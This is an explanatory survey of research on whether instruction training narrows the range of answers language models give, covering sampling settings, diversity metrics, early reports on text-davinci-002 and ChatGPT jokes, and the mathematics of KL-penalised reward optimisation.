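# Does instruction training narrow the range of answers a language model gives?

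## How a language model samples answers, and what instruction training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next piece, using a large collection of web pages, papers and code, and call the result a base model. Everything they do to it afterwards, such as teaching it to answer questions, is post-training. A tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is a base model that has been through post-training.

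A tuned model asked the same open question twenty times will often give nearly the same answer each time. Researchers call such strong concentration mode collapse (the mode of a distribution is its most common value). Base models usually give more varied answers. People disagree about whether post-training causes this difference and, if so, which part of it is responsible and whether the loss of variety matters, but they are sometimes measuring different things.

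### From the next token to a whole answer

Language models process text as tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this procedure ancestral sampling.

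The probability of a complete answer is therefore the probability of each token, given those before it, multiplied together and then by the probability of stopping after the last one. Suppose a model asked for a random number begins with the digit 1 in 40 percent of draws (the figures here are made up). After the 1, it stops 10 percent of the time and continues with a 7 half the time. After 17, it stops 98 percent of the time. The answer 1 then has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the answer 17 has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.196. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed such products for every integer up to 100. He includes the probability of stopping to distinguish the answer 1 from longer answers that begin with 1, such as 17.

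A language model's output distribution for a prompt is the probabilities of all its possible complete answers. A computer can calculate this distribution when the answer must be an integer up to 100. An open request, such as a request for a poem, has too many possible answers to list, so researchers have to draw samples and compare them.

Two settings change how the program draws tokens. Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only four continuations are possible.

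| Setting | river | thief | weaver | candle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing cut | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| T = 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| T = 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% |

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them improbable at any given step. Together, the improbable tokens come up often enough to derail a long text. When the program sampled from GPT-2's full distribution, the text drifted into gibberish.

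Both settings are part of the sampling program and don't change the model's own probabilities. They apply at every token, so their effect builds up over a long answer. As Ansari points out, a count of sampled answers reflects both the model's distribution and the sampler's effect on it. A researcher who samples at a low temperature can therefore find "collapse" in a model that has little. Raising the temperature does little to restore variety when the distribution really has collapsed. If training had pushed "river" to 99.9 percent, temperature 2 would still leave it at about 95 percent.

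### The stages of post-training

Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses this example to explain why developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect instructions paired with good answers and continue next-token training on those pairs, so the model learns to imitate the answers. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

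The next stage is usually preference optimisation, which trains the model toward answers that raters prefer. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then generates new answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the distribution it had before this stage (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another). A larger penalty weight, λ, keeps the model closer to that starting distribution.

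Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because the pairs are fixed, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that the reward acts on the model's own answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check a program can run, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the practical reason for preferring RLVR where it applies: every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so there was no reward model whose errors could steer the training. Reinforcement learning of either sort can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026),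 a practical guide to the method, compares it to a sculptor.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The institute released a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each stage, along with an RL-Zero variant that applies RLVR directly to the base model. Much of the evidence about individual stages depends on these releases. Other developers use different sequences. The model in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) went through SFT, several rounds of reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards, and a short final RLHF phase. DeepSeek's R1 went back to SFT after its first long round of reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning, and Lambert describes 2026 recipes that train several specialist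 models and then distil them into one. "Instruction training" therefore covers a range of procedures, and a finding about the InstructGPT recipe may not hold for a model whose last stage was RLVR.

### Variety of what, and plausible in which sense

Most of the research concerns repeated answers to a single prompt. A model can give varied answers to each prompt and still be monotonous across prompts, for instance by giving every essay the same layout and every story the same kind of ending. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 70 models, reports similarity between models separately from repetition within one model. Either can occur without the other. If fifteen models each used only one metaphor for time, and no two used the same one, each would repeat itself completely, but the pooled answers would be varied. If all fifteen instead drew from the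 same broad distribution, each model's answers would vary, but the models would not differ from one another. A user who sees one answer from one product would not notice either pattern.

The word "plausible" has two meanings here. Holtzman and colleagues use "plausibly come next" to describe text that is likely as a continuation, while Jiang and colleagues collect questions with many plausible answers, meaning answers a person would accept. A question about France is likely to be followed by another about Germany, which would be useless as an answer, and a fresh metaphor may be very improbable yet perfectly acceptable. If a tuned model stops producing likely but useless text, its output distribution narrows without any loss to users. The disagreement is about how much of the measured narrowing is harmless in this way.

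### Measuring variety

Consider three answers to a request for a metaphor about time:

- Time is a river that carries us along.
- The hours flow like a stream, bearing everyone toward the sea.
- Time is a thief that carries off our years.

The river and stream answers make the same comparison in almost entirely different words, while the river and thief answers share half their wording but make different comparisons. A model can therefore lose lexical diversity (variety in wording) and keep semantic diversity (variety in meaning), or the reverse.

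Researchers measure variety in wording by counting distinct words and short phrases. Because longer texts contain more distinct phrases, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, divide that count by the number expected from random draws of the same length. A model that rephrases one idea sixteen times scores well because the count measures only wording.

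Researchers usually measure differences in meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones, and take the average distance (1 minus the similarity). But answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone, which raises their similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, still had a median similarity of about 0.7, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. An average similarity of 0.8 is therefore much less alarming than a comparison with 0.11 suggests.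 They also want a human baseline, since people asked to complete "as busy as a" would repeat one another too.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, it ranges from 1, when all are identical, to K, when all are unrelated. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity table divided by K. The score has the same weakness as the embedding it uses. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas score only about 3.9 if each pair has a similarity of 0.7. That floor of 0.7 is specific to one embedding model, and others will have their own, but a Vendi score of 3 or 4 out of 16 does not by itself mean that the answers contain only three or four ideas. Agreement between the Vendi score and the average distance is also not independent confirmation when both use the same embeddings, as they do in the work of Karouzos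 and colleagues.

Another measure uses a classifier to judge whether one answer in a pair implies or contradicts the other. It detects logical disagreement that embeddings do not capture clearly, but it cannot distinguish a range of viewpoints from incoherence.

Researchers who know the probability of each answer can use entropy instead of embeddings. Entropy is the sum, over all answers, of each probability times the logarithm of its inverse. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, and its exponential is again an effective number. The four metaphors in the top row of the table have an entropy of 1.14 and an effective number of 3.1; at temperature 0.5 the effective number falls to 2.2. Entropy ignores meaning, so two phrasings of the river metaphor count as two answers unless someone groups them first. Very different distributions can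 also have similar entropy. Two answers at 50 percent each have an effective number of 2, and one answer at 87 percent with thirteen others at 1 percent each has nearly the same effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider the effective number together with the share of the most common answer.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far the output distribution is from a target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The top row of the table has a TV of 0.30 from an even split, so 30 percent of the probability would have to move to make it even. TV suits coin flips and random numbers, where the right distribution is obvious. It suits metaphors less well, because nobody knows the right distribution over them and TV doesn't account for how similar two answers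 are in meaning.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often use success over repeated attempts as an indirect sign of variety. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is right. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, and another always solves the same half and fails the rest. Both score 50 percent with one try, but with sixteen tries the first solves almost every problem while the second still scores 50 percent. However, pass@k also rises with accuracy, and a model can get the top score by repeating one method. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a direct count of different final answers.

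Majority voting takes the most common answer among the samples. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, the correct answer will usually win the vote. If the other 60 percent of samples all give the same wrong answer, voting makes that mistake nearly certain. Voting changes nothing when all samples agree, so the gain from voting is a rough measure of how much useful variety a model has left. That gain is little help in judging whether the correct answers differ from one another.

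### The question and the main positions

Few researchers doubt that tuned models repeat themselves on many prompts, but they disagree about why. Some attribute the repetition to the training objectives, which they say favour a few high-scoring answers even when many would do. Others point to the raters. If people prefer familiar-looking text when quality is equal, the model will learn that preference from their ratings. Karouzos and colleagues put more weight on the composition of the training data than on the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that SFT does not inherently narrow or widen the range of answers. It defines mode collapse relative to a target, so a model can also be too varied. Another view is that most of what disappears is error and irrelevance, and that the tuned model only does more reliably what the base model could already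 do. Schaeffer and colleagues do not address the cause. They argue that the best-known evidence for sameness across models does not establish it, though they concede that a single metaphor, the river, dominates the answers they studied. Several of these views can be true at once, since the same training run can remove both wrong sums and good metaphors.

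## Early reports from users of instruction-tuned models

The argument over RLHF and variety began largely with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post that the pseudonymous researcher janus published in November 2022 while at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post collected observations about OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002. janus took the term "mode collapse" from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model that often gets stuck producing a few similar outputs. OpenAI's test page showed the most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities, so janus could examine part of the output distribution directly as well as samples from it.

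### Fixed answers from text-davinci-002

One of the prompts was "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave very similar replies that the question has no single answer, and many of the tokens had a probability above 99 percent. The older base model davinci continued the same prompt in many different ways. janus first guessed that text-davinci-002 had overfitted to training examples of tactful answers to controversial questions. Some of the sameness may also have been intended, since an assistant is supposed to give its best answer rather than a random sample of what people might write.

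The overfitting hypothesis explained another case less well. janus asked for a greentext (a story format from the website 4chan, written in short lines) narrated by the lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired. In many samples, the narrator left soon after the story began. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included such a story, so janus concluded that the concentration had spread to text very unlike those examples.

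The random-number test became the best-known example. Asked for "a random integer between 0 and 100", davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much taller peak at 97. Under other prompts, the top number for text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with about 10 to 70 percent of the probability. People also choose random numbers unevenly, so a model that imitates them well should do the same. To avoid this problem, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker merely reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still gave the highest number too much probability. It did much better when the prompt looked like a Python session, where it spread probability more evenly than davinci. Putting the same code inside a chat removed most of the improvement.

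Two observations counted against some readers' suggestion that text-davinci-002 was simply behaving like a base model at a lower temperature. First, temperature can't change the order in which a model ranks tokens by probability, but text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's. Second, raising the temperature didn't undo the effect. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into gibberish but followed the usual template until the first nonsense token.

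janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue from the edit at temperature 0. After one edit, which said that people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, the reply still closed with exactly the same sentence as the original. janus called such endings attractors and found none in davinci, even at low temperatures. The pull was strong but not absolute, since one of the edits produced a reply that said bugs are probably real.

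A single user, janus, picked out all of these cases. They show that the effect existed and could be extreme, but the post has no sample of ordinary prompts from which to estimate how common it was. janus reported that some prompts gave varied answers and that questions and instructions were the most likely to give fixed ones. Putting a few varied examples in the prompt could also reduce the repetition. For example, text-davinci-002 described the shapes of letters badly, recombining the same few rectangles and lines, until janus showed it descriptions that each used a different approach.

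### The correction

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Over several months, janus had attributed the model's odd behaviour to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF and the company used the InstructGPT name for the models it sold. In a side note on its blog, OpenAI said only that those models used a "similar but slightly different" method.

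That method was a form of supervised fine-tuning. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model-written answers that had received high scores. It used RLHF only for the next version, text-davinci-003. The similarly named davinci-002 is a later OpenAI model that replaced the original base models.

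| Model | Training | Request for a random integer from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model | Fairly even, small peak at 42 |
| code-davinci-002 | Later base model, the probable starting point for the two below | Much like davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning, partly on highly rated model answers | Tall peak at 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | No such peak at 97 |

After the correction, the post supports a different claim, that a model can become this repetitive without any reinforcement learning in its own last stage of training. Raters' preferences and RLHF may still have contributed. Training only on answers that people scored highly still trains a model toward their preferences. And if OpenAI took the model-written answers from models it had trained with RLHF, as janus suspected, text-davinci-002 could have copied a narrowness that RLHF had produced.

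The comparison with davinci was also flawed, because OpenAI probably didn't make text-davinci-002 from davinci. janus mentioned this in a footnote and named code-davinci-002 as the more likely starting point. The mismatch seems to matter little for random numbers, since davinci and code-davinci-002 gave similar distributions. No such comparison is available for the question about bugs or the greentext.

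### A comparison with an RLHF model

The release of text-davinci-003 made a direct test possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published in March 2023 by other researchers at Conjecture, compared a base model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The five prompts each led up to a number. Two came from janus: the plain request for a random integer and a conversation in which an AI assistant thinks of one. A third asked for a number "uniformly at random". The last two imitated computer sessions, one in Python and one on a Linux command line, in which a program was about to print its result.

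For each prompt, they estimated the entropy of the next token. OpenAI's interface did not return the probability of every token, so they added bars showing the largest value the entropy could have. On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not concentrate its probability on 97. On the prompt that asked for a uniform choice, the base model had the lowest entropy. On the other four prompts, the models' entropies followed no consistent order.

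This is good evidence that the peak at 97 was peculiar to one model and not a general result of RLHF. It is weaker evidence about whether post-training narrows the choice of numbers. Two of the five prompts were computer sessions, and janus had already reported that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even numbers in a Python session, so finding no difference on those prompts was to be expected. Those two prompts were also rewritten as questions and answers, and early attempts produced no collapse. Later researchers have measured number choice exactly, on many more models.

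They also re-ran the greentext on davinci. In six of ten completions somebody left within a few lines, three fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. The early exit was therefore a likely turn for that story even without post-training. But they sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes a continuation that was originally twice as likely as another about ten times as likely. Their result is some evidence of which ending is most likely, but very little evidence of how much the base model's stories vary at temperature 1.

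Their explanation was the KL penalty, a restraint that ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. They used it to derive mathematical limits on how much entropy can change, but added that these limits might be too loose to matter in practice. The penalty would also fail to protect variety if supervised fine-tuning had left none, since penalizing departures from a narrow distribution helps keep it narrow.

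After publication, commenters pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, and the post switched its main comparison to code-davinci-002. Its authors conceded that the uniform-choice result was weaker than they had hoped, since text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range. They added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which came out just after they had finished writing, described an RLHF model with lower entropy and worse calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched its accuracy less well than before. They also acknowledged that models pushed too hard toward a reward have lower entropy. In the end they claimed only that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people assumed, and that they knew of no strong argument for blaming RLHF more than fine-tuning. One of them wrote in the comments that the aim had never been to call janus's results wrong.

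### High entropy, same ending

The pseudonymous writer Gwern was not persuaded by *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, and argued in a comment under it that measuring the entropy of the next token can miss the sameness that users complain about. A model may have many ways to word each sentence and still tell the same story every time. Suppose a story has a hundred points at which the model is equally likely to choose either of two words. The model can then write 2¹⁰⁰ different texts, with one bit of entropy at each of those points, without changing the plot.

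Gwern's example was an anecdote that janus had heard from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. Its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. janus noted that text-davinci-002 instead gave different fixed answers to different kinds of prompt, and suggested that a model's separate fixed answers might merge into one as training for reward continues.

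The wedding story is second-hand and includes no counts, and Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. The reward was also unusual, since developers don't normally train a product for cheerfulness alone. In a better-documented case, with a reward closer to ordinary practice, OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that people would like, and published samples from a version that it had deliberately over-optimized. Those summaries all followed one odd template, down to repeated misspellings such as "postponees". Together the two cases are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce extreme sameness when nothing restrains it. They are little help in judging a model trained with a KL penalty and stopped in time.

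Gwern's objection applies to stories and poems, for which the follow-up had no comparable measurements. It does not apply to the random numbers, because each answer is a single token and the token's entropy directly measures the variety of answers. For stories and poems, Gwern's impression was that davinci was the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, the reverse of the number results. In an evening of trying to write *waka*, a form of Japanese verse, Gwern got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and even form. This is one reader's judgement, and such judgements can change. Gwern at first found GPT-4 easy to steer away from its default style of poem, then retracted that, unsure whether OpenAI's updates had made the model worse or the first impression had been too generous.

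Gwern proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings. A co-author of the follow-up replied that they had tried this and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart. Later researchers have had more success comparing whole stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) collected judgements of narrative similarity from people and from three automatic methods, for stories by ten models and by human writers who had answered prompts on the forum r/WritingPrompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The study compared models with many different people, so it supports Gwern's point about plots but doesn't identify the training stage responsible.

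### Twenty-five jokes

Most users encountered the effect in ChatGPT, where the most cited evidence is a count of jokes. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times between 22 and 31 January 2023, about two months after its release. They rotated ten wordings of the request and opened a new conversation each time so that earlier jokes could not influence later ones. One of the wordings sometimes produced several jokes at once, so they collected 1,008 in total. After they removed opening phrases and grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for more than 90 percent of the total.

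The four most common jokes accounted for about half of the 1,008 responses: a scarecrow that wins an award for being outstanding in his field, a tomato that sees the salad dressing, a maths book with too many problems, and atoms that make up everything. All but one of the responses were in question-and-answer form. The 25 most common jokes were all already on the internet, and about half of the other 99 responses were variations on them, such as a sad physics book in place of the maths book.

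The repetition was less complete than in janus's examples. Based on the published counts, two separate requests would produce the same joke about one time in thirteen. The repetition also partly reflected the model's default behavior. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for jokes about cats, physics students or machine learning, ChatGPT fitted the new subject into the familiar question-and-answer pattern, with mixed success. People asked for a joke usually repeat an old one too, so without a human comparison it is hard to say how unusual 25 jokes is.

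In the overview *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern suggests that developers paid little attention to the loss of variety because post-training greatly improves the default answer, while the loss is visible only across a large collection of answers.

Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that ChatGPT had memorised the jokes it repeated most during training, for example at the RLHF stage. They couldn't check, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor its training data. They also had no base model for comparison and couldn't control the sampling temperature on the public web page. Later evidence suggests that RLHF isn't necessary for this kind of repetition. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Three are the joke about atoms, and four are about a chicken that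 goes to a séance to get to the other side. This repetition may still come indirectly from ChatGPT. Gwern points out that so many developers train on text ChatGPT wrote or edited that a model can learn its patterns without going through RLHF itself.

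## Why the training objectives favour a few answers

The early reports established that tuned models could repeat themselves, but not which part of training was responsible. Theorists study the training objective, which is the quantity that a training method maximises or minimises. They work out which output distribution would score best and check whether it is narrow. If it is, a model that repeats itself may be well trained by the standard of that objective. These calculations describe the result of running training to the end. Developers usually stop sooner, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

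### Answering instead of sampling

Some of the narrowing is deliberate. In a comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano wrote that the goal for text-davinci-002 was to do what the user asked as well as it could, which is a different task from sampling from everything a person might have written. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 80 percent. A model that samples will answer "yes" about four times in five and "no" the rest of the time, while an assistant that meets the goal Christiano described will answer "probably" every time.

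A fixed answer does better than a varied one even when "probably" is not an option. If claims of this kind are true 80 percent of the time, a model that always answers "yes" is right 80 percent of the time. A model that answers "yes" in 80 percent of samples and "no" in 20 percent is right only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Any training that rewards correct answers will therefore favour the constant "yes". Christiano acknowledged a drawback. He expected a model that was not competent enough to answer "probably" to answer "yes" every time, and nobody could then read its uncertainty from its probabilities.

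That argument covers questions with a best answer, but a request for a metaphor has many good answers. Christiano pointed out that a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so the score can't depend on what else the language model would have written. People's preferences do depend on that, for instance when a user asks for several drafts and picks a favourite. Suppose the river metaphor pleases half of all readers and the thief metaphor pleases the other half. A single draft has a 50 percent chance of pleasing a reader whichever metaphor it uses, so a reward for single answers gives the same score to a model that always writes about rivers and a model that chooses between the two metaphors at random each time. If each model writes two drafts, the first still pleases only 50 percent of readers, while the second pleases 75 percent.

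Expected reward is the average of the answers' scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. A random mixture can tie with the best fixed answer if several answers share the top score, but it can never do better. Gwern made the same point in another comment there, saying that RLHF doesn't penalise a model for telling every user the same knock-knock joke if that joke is even slightly better than the others. Christiano thought that a model would still learn to randomise sensibly in the limit, but that this might take orders of magnitude more ratings.

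None of this explains why narrowness would spread to text as unusual as the lawyer's greentext. Christiano guessed that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give its temperature-0 answer wherever it can, and that this carries over to new kinds of prompt. He compared the effect to scaling up all the model's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), though he said the real change was a little more complicated. Scaling alone would be equivalent to lowering the temperature, and janus's random-number results had already made that explanation unlikely. Christiano's guess is more plausible as an explanation of why narrowness spreads than of which answers the model favours.

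### Imitating one answer or many

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward. The loss for each training example is −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the target answer y. If a prompt has only one target, the loss falls as that probability rises, and it reaches zero only when the model gives the target with certainty. Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who asked what a human labeller should write as the correct response to "give me a random number between 1 and 10". Any number is a fine response, but a model that learns the labeller's answer perfectly will no longer choose at random. Karpathy added that every prompt without a unique answer has the same problem, though it is less visible.

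The result changes if one prompt has several targets. Suppose half of the training answers to a request for a metaphor use the river, 30 percent the thief and 20 percent a weaver. A model that reproduces those proportions has an average loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. A model that gives the river 98 percent and the others 1 percent each has an average loss of 2.31, because each thief or weaver in the data adds a large loss. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the targets plus the KL divergence from the targets to the model. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. When the targets vary, the objective of supervised fine-tuning therefore penalises a model for collapsing onto one answer.

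Real datasets fall between these cases. They usually pair each prompt with one answer, but they contain many similar prompts. A network that has not memorised the individual pairs will learn from a thousand poems on different subjects much as it would from a thousand answers to one request. How much variety survives should then depend on how often the developer repeats the data and how much the answers to similar prompts differ. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite overfitting during supervised fine-tuning and rigid chat templates among the factors that can reduce variety before preference training starts. The séance jokes in the previous section came from a model at that stage.

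A model that imitates its source faithfully also copies any narrowness in that source, and training only on answers that scored well narrows the range further. Suppose a model uses the river metaphor in 50 percent of its answers and the other two metaphors in 30 and 20 percent, and raters give top marks to 60 percent of the river answers but only 30 percent of the others. Fine-tuning on the top-rated answers changes the proportions to 67, 20 and 13 percent. Repeating the procedure with the new model's answers changes them to 80, 12 and 8 percent. Each round doubles the odds of a river answer, although no step uses reinforcement learning.

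In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe how filtering selects answers that approximate a distribution the reward has already concentrated. Supervised fine-tuning then moves the model toward that distribution. This is a likely explanation for the narrow range of answers from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained partly in this way.

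### The optimum under a KL penalty

Preference optimisation replaces the fixed targets with a reward r(y) for each answer. Write π_ref(y) for the probability of an answer under the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. With a KL penalty of weight λ, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference. The distribution that maximises the whole expression is

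π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving this formula for the reward gives r(y) = λ log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + λ log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*). The first term is a constant, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. Direct preference optimisation derives its loss from the same formula, so in theory it has the same optimum.

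Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / λ).

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. The table shows this for a prompt with two possible answers.

| λ | Start 50/50, first answer has 0.2 more reward | Start 90/10, second answer has 0.2 more reward | Start 90/10, equal rewards |
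|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55/45 | 88/12 | 90/10 |
| 0.2 | 73/27 | 77/23 | 90/10 |
| 0.1 | 88/12 | 55/45 | 90/10 |
| 0.05 | 98/2 | 14/86 | 90/10 |

Developers usually convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. A reward gap of 0.2 is therefore a mild preference, with raters choosing the first answer 55 percent of the time. At λ = 1 the optimal model also gives the first answer 55 percent of the time, but at λ = 0.05 it does so 98 percent of the time. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so a value of λ means little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

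GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. In their example, two answers are equally likely under the reference, their rewards differ by 0.1, and λ is 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. At the optimum, the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. More computing power, cleaner data or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to this distribution. In their small simulations, training with a low λ also put nearly all the probability on the highest-reward action.

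Raising λ only partly solves the problem, because it also makes bad answers more likely. Suppose a reference model writes a river metaphor 5 percent of the time, a thief metaphor 5 percent of the time and useless text the other 90 percent, and the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. At λ = 0.1, the optimum is 73 percent river, 27 percent thief and almost no useless text. Raising λ to 0.3 brings the two metaphors closer, to 42 and 30 percent, but increases useless text to 27 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues also saw this trade-off in their simulations.

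Developers also tend to choose λ without considering variety. Another commenter under janus's post pointed out that OpenAI had compared settings for WebGPT, a question-answering model, by having people judge how factual its answers were. Judges who see one answer at a time have no reason to prefer a setting that lets the model give several different answers. The commenter guessed that OpenAI would have kept the model closer to its reference if the judges had seen three story ideas from each version.

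The argument requires answers to differ in reward. One reason equally good answers might receive different scores is error in the reward model. Suppose a prompt has a very large number of equally good and equally likely answers, and the reward model's scores for them follow a bell curve around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the formula, the effective number of answers falls to about 61 percent of its original value at λ = 0.1 and to about 14 percent at λ = 0.05. This happens even if the scores don't favour any particular style. The misspelt template in OpenAI's over-optimised summaries is probably an extreme case of reward model errors determining which answer the trained model gives.

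Answers can also narrow because raters favour qualities that are easy to judge. Gwern suggested that ChatGPT's early poems nearly always rhymed because most people can tell whether a poem rhymes, but few can confidently judge free verse. At a low λ, a small, consistent preference for rhyme would be enough for it to displace everything else. Gwern's explanation is a guess based on reading many poems, with no ratings to test it.

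The same formula can also widen a distribution. In the table's middle column, the second answer starts at 10 percent, and the two answers become equally likely at a λ somewhat below 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that whenever the initially less likely of two answers has the higher reward, exactly one value of λ makes them equally likely. They predicted a value of 0.132 for two peaks in one of their simulations, and the more likely peak in the trained distribution did change between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10. KL-penalised training therefore doesn't always reduce entropy, though it usually does when λ is small and the rewards are uneven.

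### When every correct answer earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. The exponential factor between two correct answers is then exp(0) = 1, so they keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of λ. For example, a reference model might solve a problem by a common method in 45 percent of attempts and by a rare method in 3 percent, and get it wrong in the other 52 percent. Training with a small λ removes nearly all the wrong answers and raises the two methods to about 94 and 6 percent, which keeps the odds between them at 15 to 1. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, training also left a 15-fold ratio unchanged.

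They count this as a failure of variety because they call a distribution "multimodal" only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, the rare method should end up about as likely as the common one. But in this example the rare method's probability has doubled, and the relative probabilities of the correct methods haven't changed. The result shows that this kind of training won't correct an imbalance that the reference model already had. It does not explain how a tuned model could become less varied than its base model among correct answers, and it implies that an optimally trained one would not. If researchers do find such a loss after training with verifiable rewards, the cause must lie outside the formula, such as the path that training takes or a reward that also depends on length or format.

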